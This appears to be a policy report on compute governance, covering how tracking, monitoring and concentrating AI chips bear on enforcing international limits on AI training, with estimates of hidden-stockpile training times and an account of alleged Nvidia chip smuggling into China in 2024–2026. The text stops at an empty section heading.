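# How failures to track AI chips, monitor their use and keep their supply concentrated could make limits on AI development unenforceable

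## What limits on AI training require of the hardware

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it depends on. Developers train the largest models in data centres full of AI chips, which are processors for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A government that can monitor and control those chips has some influence over who trains large models and how large the models get. Several proposals would use that influence to establish a restraint regime, meaning a set of rules, probably international, that halts, slows or steers the training of advanced AI and lets each state check that the others comply. No such regime exists. Whether governments could enforce one depends a good deal on facts about hardware, such as who bought which chips and where those chips are now.

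### Why chips are the usual point of control

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute") to make an AI model. Data and algorithms are hard to keep from anyone because a published file or idea is easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Skill is hard even to measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other three.

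AI hardware is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and each type has a known speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with only a few firms and factories making AI chips or their essential inputs. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes most of the advanced ones. It relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip features and which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

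Regulators can also set a numerical limit on compute. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Models have tended to become more capable as developers used more training compute, which grew about 350-million-fold for notable systems in the thirteen years to 2023. A training limit, an amount of training compute above which the rules forbid a training run, therefore also roughly limits capability. The limit is only rough because some small, specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute, and better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations.

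Sastry and colleagues also caution that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a regulator who finds a data centre still does not know what its chips are doing.

### Training and inference, tracking and monitoring

During training, chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal parameters to improve its performance. Inference is the running of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run one copy of the finished model. Inference still uses more chips than training across the industry, because so many people run copies at once.

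This gap is the main reason proposals target training. A rule against training a dangerous model has to reach only large clusters, while a rule against running one would have to reach every small cluster that could hold a copy, including a stolen copy. Sastry and colleagues add that a model can do harm far from where it is run, for example by producing a pathogen design that can be sent anywhere. They expect deployment to be regulated too, but think this would not be enough for the most severe risks.

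The regulator therefore has to track chips, which means knowing where they are and who holds them, and monitor them, which means checking what they are doing. Even a perfect register of chips would not show whether a data centre was answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, since the same chips can do both. Tracking can rely on sales records and inspections, or on location verification, meaning any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. Some methods would use attestation, a cryptographically signed message that a chip issues about its identity or state. The regulator cannot monitor untracked chips, which are those whose location or holder the parties to a regime do not know.

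### A draft agreement with numbers in it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful draft agreement for seeing what limits on AI training require of the hardware. They work at MIRI, which holds that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their agreement would bind a coalition led by the United States and China until people know how to build such systems safely, possibly for decades.

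The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, so that different kinds of chip add up. Its main limits are these:

| What a party wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further train a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Train with more than 10²² FLOP but below the bans | Allowed only with prior approval, under monitoring, and with methods from an approved list |
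| Train with less than 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Keep more than 16 H100e together or on one network | Allowed only in a declared, monitored site |

Scher and colleagues propose strict limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the threshold above which they would ban training. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed the threshold. They set it low on purpose, because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it and because algorithms keep improving. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many, and a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need further study.

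Around the limits the draft puts five sets of duties.

Within 120 days, each state must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, ensure it is in a declared site and hand over a register of the chips' locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners keep their property, and a large data centre can stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster may have to send it to a larger site and use it remotely.

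Monitors would track new AI chips from the factory onwards, starting with the manufacture of the die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the die in most leading AI chips. They would then track packaging, sale and installation. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would check how the chips are used, starting with people on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the work that operators say they did. If these gave too little assurance, the chips would be turned off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

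The draft restricts research on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Without these restrictions, its other limits would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, which means that smaller and smaller clusters would need monitoring.

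Finally, the United States and China verify each other's compliance. Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and both states keep using their own intelligence services to look for cheating.

The drafters argue that old chips are worth finding even if new production will soon dwarf them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock. A hidden stockpile that can train a forbidden model is just as dangerous at one per cent of all chips as at ten. That seems right, and it sets a demanding standard, because a state could account for nearly all its chips and still fall short. The drafters also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because Washington and Beijing would each assume that the other was holding chips back.

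### How the option could disappear

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Barnett, who helped to write it, takes up the question that this leaves: if governments came to want such a regime later, could they still have it? His argument, so far as it concerns hardware, runs like this:

1. Governments may one day judge that further frontier AI development carries unacceptable risks.
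2. They would then need to act on training, because containing a dangerous model after someone has trained it is much harder.
3. A training limit holds only if states can locate the large clusters, bring them into monitored sites and satisfy their rivals that they have done so.
4. The regime therefore becomes infeasible if states cannot track existing chips, cannot track new ones, or cannot trust the monitoring.
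5. Some of these failures would be difficult to undo, and nobody knows how to recognise the point at which it is too late. So governments should act early.

The opening premise requires only that governments might reach that judgement, whether or not they would be right. The premise about training depends mostly on the difficulty of deleting a model. The parameters of the top open models fit into about a terabyte, ordinary training spreads copies across many chips, and no one can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The premise also depends on the present gap between training and inference, which could narrow.

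The requirement to satisfy rivals makes the regime difficult to carry out. A government could gather up all its chips and still be unable to prove it, particularly if some of its data centres belong to the military.

Of the three failures, Barnett discusses losing track of existing chips at greatest length. Smuggled chips leave no formal records for investigators to follow. The wider problem is diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces those terms. States that refuse to take part in limits may build up large stocks, and governments that expect a ban may hoard chips. Tracking is easier for now because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. In his table, Barnett rates this failure "difficult" to reverse. He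 is slightly more pessimistic in the text, where he writes that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible", though a state's leaders could choose to reveal chips it had hidden.

He also rates losing track of new production "difficult", but considers it much easier to prevent because so few plants make the chips and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. He rates a failure of monitoring "reversible", whether owners find ways to fool the checks or rivals merely suspect that they have, presumably because inspectors can still reach the chips and better instruments could restore trust. All three ratings are his judgements rather than measurements.

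### Infeasible, or only more costly

Barnett separates developments that make restraint more burdensome or more intrusive from those that make it infeasible, a distinction that affects how much can be concluded from the three failures. Restraint becomes more burdensome when states must give up something valuable, such as the use of existing models, and more intrusive when inspectors must look into smaller clusters or examine what a company runs in more detail. It becomes infeasible when states could not confirm compliance even if they accepted a great deal of both burden and intrusion.

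By that standard, distrust of monitoring need not end a regime. His fallback is to power the chips down while inspectors from rival states watch. The world would lose the benefits of inference on those chips, which would be a very large loss, but the training limit would stand, so Premise 4 above is too strong on this point. The draft agreement provides a similar fallback for new production by requiring unmonitored plants to stop, although the rule binds only states that have joined, and a country with its own chip industry could stay out. There is no equivalent for existing chips that nobody can find, because inspectors cannot switch them off.

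Barnett admits that nobody knows how many such chips would be too many, and that governments may learn where the threshold was only after passing it. He concludes that they should take precautions now, which he considers a relatively small burden. The uncertainty also somewhat weakens his title's claim that the window is closing. Without a known threshold, one can show that the spread of chips is closing the window, but not how far it has closed.

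Even perfect control of hardware would not be enough. Published estimates of how much algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If this progress continued for long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be able to train a dangerous model, and a register of data centres would then be useless.

### Slowing and steering need most of it too

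Barnett concludes that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same infrastructure as stopping it. A government that wants developers to use certain safety techniques, or to go more slowly in certain areas, has to be able to monitor training runs if it wants high assurance that they are complying. If it slows its own companies while rivals carry on, pressure to drop the policy will build, so it also needs a way to check on the rivals.

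An earlier comparison supports him, though it comes from the same institute. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans, ranging from a treaty with licences for developers to a strategy in which states deter one another by threatening sabotage. Every plan needed substantial control over compute, through tracking, monitoring or limits on manufacturing, but the controls differed between plans. A worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, for example, might delay dangerous AI for decades without anyone governing the existing stock, but only if the hardware needed for dangerous AI does not exist yet. That assumption becomes less likely to hold with every year of chip production.

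Other kinds of regulation require much less of the hardware. A government can make AI companies liable for the harm they cause, or require them to report the results of their own safety tests, without knowing where every chip is. Barnett accepts this, but says that such a government is settling for considerably lower assurance. Untracked chips are a much smaller problem for anyone content with that level.

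## How many untracked chips would defeat a training limit

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, as Barnett admits, partly because nobody knows which future model would be dangerous. But we can work out how long the owner of a hidden stockpile would need to finish a forbidden training run.

### Counting in chip-days

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of peak speed, one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations (FLOP) a day. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount that would take one H100 about 29,000 days. Sixteen H100s, the most that their draft lets anyone keep undeclared, would take about five years, and a thousand would take 29 days.

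The drafters estimate that the run would take two years on 16 chips, or about 11,700 chip-days. They assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The figures here could therefore be two or three times too high for a skilled team. On the other hand, these figures leave out the trial runs that developers usually make first.

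The draft's limit on further training of older models looks weaker. It is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, so 16 chips would reach it in six months, or in about ten weeks under the drafters' assumptions.

Frontier training runs are far larger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is about 14.5 million chip-days, or 145 days on 100,000 chips. A run of that size would take about 40 years on the thousand chips that could break the draft's ban in a month.

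A thousand untracked chips are enough to exceed the training limit but far too few to repeat the largest training runs of 2025. With today's algorithms, a model trained just past the limit would be weaker than many that anyone can already download.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the world's chip stock, which is why the drafters care about the number of missing chips rather than their share. But a larger stock requires a more accurate register. To keep fewer than a thousand chips untracked, governments would have to account for more than 99.9% of a stock of one million and more than 99.99% of a stock of ten million. The job therefore gets harder as production grows, even if a shrinking share of chips goes untracked.

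### How long a hidden run can last

A patient cheat needs fewer chips, but there is a limit to useful patience. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a run that lasts too long will lose to one that starts later with better resources. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

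The three terms are the yearly growth rates, continuously compounded, of computing power per dollar, of the efficiency of training software and of spending. With recent growth of 1.37 times, 3 times and 3.5 times a year, T is about four and a half months. Under the draft agreement Rahman assumes that growth would slow to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, and T becomes 740 days, or about two years. The number of H100s a cheat would need then depends on the deadline:

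| Training run | Chips to finish in 30 days | In 4.5 months | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's ban) | 960 | 210 | 40 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 37,000 | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 480,000 | 106,000 | 20,000 |

By slowing everyone else down, the regime would make each hidden chip about five times as useful, because its owner could keep a training run going five times as long without falling behind.

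Longer runs give investigators more time to discover a secret project. If the chance of discovery were 5% each month, to take an illustrative figure, a project would have a 79% chance of staying hidden for four and a half months and a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. Rahman expects this to push cheats towards shorter runs, though these need more chips, which cost more and make the operation more visible.

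Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By these estimates, a run the size of Grok 4's would need a findable site at any of the speeds in the table, if its chips were all in one place. A run just over the draft's limit could use a site that investigators might well miss.

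Chips also break, and someone evading the limit may be unable to buy replacements. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or roughly one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 14 failures whether it used 16 chips or a thousand, because the total chip time is the same. That is nearly one failure per chip for the owner of 16 chips, but the owner of a thousand would hardly notice.

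If every failure destroyed a chip and there were no spares, the owner of 16 chips would need about eleven years to finish the five-year run. A cheat with 10,000 chips who attempted a run the size of Grok 4's would need nearly seven years instead of four. This is a worst case, since technicians can often repair a fault or restart the machine. Still, it suggests that cutting off spares would most delay long runs on small stockpiles.

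There is less evidence about how chips age. Scher and colleagues say the lifecycle of an AI chip is typically a few years, but presumably owners retire chips partly because better ones come out. If a regime stopped better chips from appearing, owners would have more reason to keep the old ones running. Nobody yet knows how H100s hold up over ten years of constant use, because Nvidia only began shipping them in 2022.

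### Small clusters that pool their work

Chips scattered across many sites used to be much less useful for training than chips in one place. In the standard method, many copies of a model train at once on different data and combine their changes after every step, which requires the very fast connections inside a data centre. Newer methods, such as the DiLoCo family, let each copy train alone for many steps before the copies exchange a compressed summary of what has changed.

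Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that these methods often cut the communication between copies by a factor of as much as 500, which could make ordinary internet connections fast enough. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation spreads a run over several sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in overall charge. The main attraction of distributed training, which OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, is that no single site has to supply all the power. Start-ups have moved towards decentralised training by training models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. These models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size, but the start-ups were mainly trying to show that such training was possible.

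The greatest threat to a regime is a single cheat who splits one training run among clusters too small to need declaring. Rahman's simulations suggest that such clusters could together carry out a run larger than the draft allows, and that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as in one data centre.

There is less evidence for this as runs get larger. The largest published DiLoCo-type run, Covenant-72B (2026), used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under half the draft's limit and about a thousandth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. Rahman's efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulations extrapolate them to up to 250 times as many. Rahman considers it a robust finding that distributed runs can cross the proposed limits, but reports substantial uncertainty about the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP. The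 methods are also still improving. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2026, can handle machine failures and different kinds of chip in one run, which would suit someone with a mixed collection of smuggled hardware.

None of this reduces the number of chip-days a training run needs. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to stay relevant because communicating less does not reduce the computing required. A scattered run needs more chips than a concentrated one because it wastes some of its computing. Rahman concludes that a register covering most of the world's chips would be especially effective against scattered runs.

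Distributed training does make searching for large, power-hungry sites less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the methods keep scaling, frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. That seems possible, and enforcement would then depend much more on knowing who holds each chip.

Rahman also proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Each copy of the model has to fit into its cluster's memory, or else the cheat must split it across clusters and send far more data over slow links. A rule that counts only computing speed lets people train larger models by using older chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would cut the largest model that fits on an undeclared cluster from 240 billion parameters to about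 91 billion. A cheat would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

The draft agreement now includes this limit. It would make evasion more expensive without preventing it, and more sites would mean more staff who might talk. Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size if that is not enough, though inspectors would then have to look for clusters even smaller than the ones they already struggle to find.

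### Better algorithms need fewer chips

The calculation has also held algorithms fixed. Algorithmic progress, which here includes better training data as well as better methods, reduces the chip-days themselves.

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. The drafters rely on the standard estimate, a threefold fall each year, which Ho and colleagues (2024) derived from models of 2012 to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimates a yearly fall of about 3.5-fold, but warns that part of its estimate rests on only two families of models.

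Studies of more recent models tend to find faster progress. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far, and fitted a line through them. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60-fold. A similar check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave results from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

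Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, so each trend line is fitted to only a few data points.

The choice of rate makes an enormous difference. Starting from 100,000 H100s for 145 days, the number of chips needed to match Grok 4 in the same time would fall like this:

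| Years of progress | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 | Less than 1 |

The last cell is a good reason to doubt that the highest rate could continue. There is also some evidence that small clusters benefit less from progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from this and later improvements exceeds 20,000-fold. Two such scale-dependent changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, according to the paper.

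If that is right, much of the measured progress came from developers using more compute, and a ban on large runs would itself slow progress. It would also make Barnett's end point, a dangerous model trained on one consumer graphics card, much further off.

The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the headline figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI also points out that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Some of that improvement comes from distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If a regime left existing models running, violators could still use distillation, at least to catch up with those models.

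### Whether tracking is still worth the trouble

Tracking chips is usually defended as a way to delay violations of a training limit, even if compute requirements fall this fast and any hidden stockpile eventually becomes big enough. The same arithmetic can be used to calculate the length of the delay.

A cheat with a thousand chips who wants to match Grok 4 in 145 days must wait for the compute required to fall a hundredfold. That takes about four years if the requirement falls threefold a year, two years if it falls tenfold and just over one if it falls sixtyfold. If better tracking leaves the cheat with only a hundred chips, the wait grows by about two years at the slowest rate, one year at the middle rate and seven months at the fastest. The objection is therefore largely right at the top of the range, where an enormous effort to find nine-tenths of the missing chips would delay the cheat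 by little more than half a year.

Restrictions on research would lengthen the wait considerably. Rahman assumes that under the draft agreement, training software would still improve by 50% a year. At that rate, the cheat with a thousand chips would wait about eleven years, and finding nine-tenths of the chips would add nearly six more. Tracking therefore delays a cheat far more when research is also restricted. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting longer than a few months would probably need some such restrictions.

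The modelling assumption that states could hold progress to 50% a year is much less certain, since no one has tested it. In the regime's favour, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such discovery might come with little warning. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

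Even slow progress in training efficiency adds up over the decades the drafters have in mind. If efficiency improves by 50% a year, the compute needed to train a given model falls more than 3,000-fold in twenty years. A single undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could then train a model matching Grok 4 in about nine months, using less compute than the draft's ban allows. It would take longer before such a cluster could train more capable models, and the coalition could lower its limits in the meantime. But lower limits would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

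## Chips smuggled into China, 2024–2026

Someone with a thousand untracked H100s could break the draft agreement's ban in a month, and smugglers have already moved more than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that the plea deal in one case, involving the company Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers still want them. American chips are faster and more plentiful than the ones Chinese developers can buy legally, and have more mature software, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, just two used Chinese chips. An industry executive quoted in The Economist's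 *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* put the mark-up on banned chips at 30–50%.

### Where the records stop

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, which they sell to cloud companies directly or through distributors and resellers. The final owner may then rent the servers to somebody else. Nvidia expected to sell more than 6 million AI chips in 2025. As The Economist points out, the company is several steps removed from the people who use them.

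Each company in this chain knows its own customers, but nobody has to keep a record of the whole chain. In 2025 CNAS recommended that BIS adopt a new rule requiring a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled chip. BIS did not add chip licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil until November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Before that, a sale to an ordinary Malaysian company presumably left an invoice and a customs entry, but often no licence application for BIS to examine.

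CNAS considers two large-scale smuggling routes the most likely. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small quantities of chips from resellers outside China and send them to China. In the second, a real cloud company acts as a front, ordering large quantities from server makers or the chip designer and re-exporting some of them. The two largest alleged cases each involve a single big buyer in Southeast Asia.

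### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers had many of them repackaged and shipped to China. The indictment gives a value for only some of the servers shipped to China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

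The larger figure is therefore what the company bought, which could be well above what reached China. But prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China and that the company had no capacity to store or use so many.

They also allege that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers, with labels from the real ones, to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Sun allegedly lied to the inspecting officer in December 2025 about servers that had already gone to China. If this is true, it matters for the draft agreement's register of chips, because inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels could have mistaken the dummies for the real servers.

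Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

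Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine more people for allegedly helping to forge documents that concealed illegal server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which cites a report by Ars Technica. The nine reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees.

Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that there was a scheme. The amounts remain allegations.

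### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, buys Nvidia chips and rents them out from data centres. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it had imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia's staff had visited its sites and catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for.

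A gap like this doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could have been in storage. Nvidia gave roughly that explanation. It told Bloomberg in November 2025 that everything was where it should be, and in December that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It did not say how many chips it found, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this.

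Nvidia and Megaspeed deny that anyone diverted chips. Nvidia said its internal review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed says it follows all export rules. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found Megaspeed's ownership opaque and thinks some of the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

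Bloomberg reported more discrepancies in November 2026. Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually did. The shortfall matches the number of missing chips, though Stanciuc does not connect the two. Nvidia could not or did not correctly report how many of its own chips a single large customer had bought.

Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department allowed it to send parts and replacement components. It isn't clear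 whether that permission covers the November imports.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Commerce and Justice departments then published a joint account of their investigation, which Commerce had opened in 2024. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (The Legal 500, 2026) notes that the account announced no charges against Megaspeed. About a week later, Commerce put the company on a blacklist, so American firms now need a licence to sell to it (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Singapore's police are also investigating. No court has found that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

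### Estimating what nobody caught

Public cases presumably account for only some of the smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated the rest in two ways, reasoning that every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere and reach a buyer in China.

Starting from the supply chain, the diversion model works like this:

1. Add up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that failed. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.
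2. Reduce the total for claims that may be false or overstated. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what people report is accurate. It also assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs.
3. Divide by the share of smuggling that becomes public, for which Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%.

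The result is a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nearly all of the range in Epoch AI's estimate comes from the third step, the detection rate, as a rough calculation shows. Using the midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges reduces the alleged total to about 190,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, close to Epoch AI's simulated median. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and one of 80% would give 190,000.

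The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch AI's estimate was influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and its 90% interval runs from 10% to 80% in the text but only to 60% in a note. Epoch AI expects smuggled chips to be detected more often than smuggled drugs, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. Enforcement officials seem to think they miss a lot. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has said he worries that the cases it catches are "just the tip of the iceberg". Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga quote him in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026).

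Using a single detection rate could still mislead. If investigators notice billion-dollar schemes much more often than million-dollar ones, the undetected remainder may be smaller than estimated. The total also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which make up about nine-tenths of the alleged H100e. Leaving out Megaspeed would lower the rough figure of 610,000 to about 440,000.

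The resale model estimates smuggling from dealers' sales in China, where reporters found dozens of dealers selling banned chips fairly openly. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000, a range from CNAS). It allows for much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* cites a Financial Times report that dealers sold $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China in three months of that year. Epoch AI then scales up the total, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. It gets a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

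Epoch AI combined the models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

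Averaging the two models gives a narrower interval than either model alone, which is right only if their errors are independent. They share some cases and both depend on the same sort of investigative reporting, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, which seems overconfident because its diversion model allows for 180,000.

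### Other estimates

Epoch AI compares its figures with CNAS's for 2024 and with a projection for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 |
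| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimates are 25–30% higher in number of chips but more than 50% higher in H100-equivalents (H100e), because it assumes that smugglers moved more powerful chips. It assumes fewer of the old A100s in 2024, and that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which dealers told the Financial Times was the most sought after.

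The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. An error in CNAS's guess about how much a typical dealer sells would affect all three.

### A gap in the trade records

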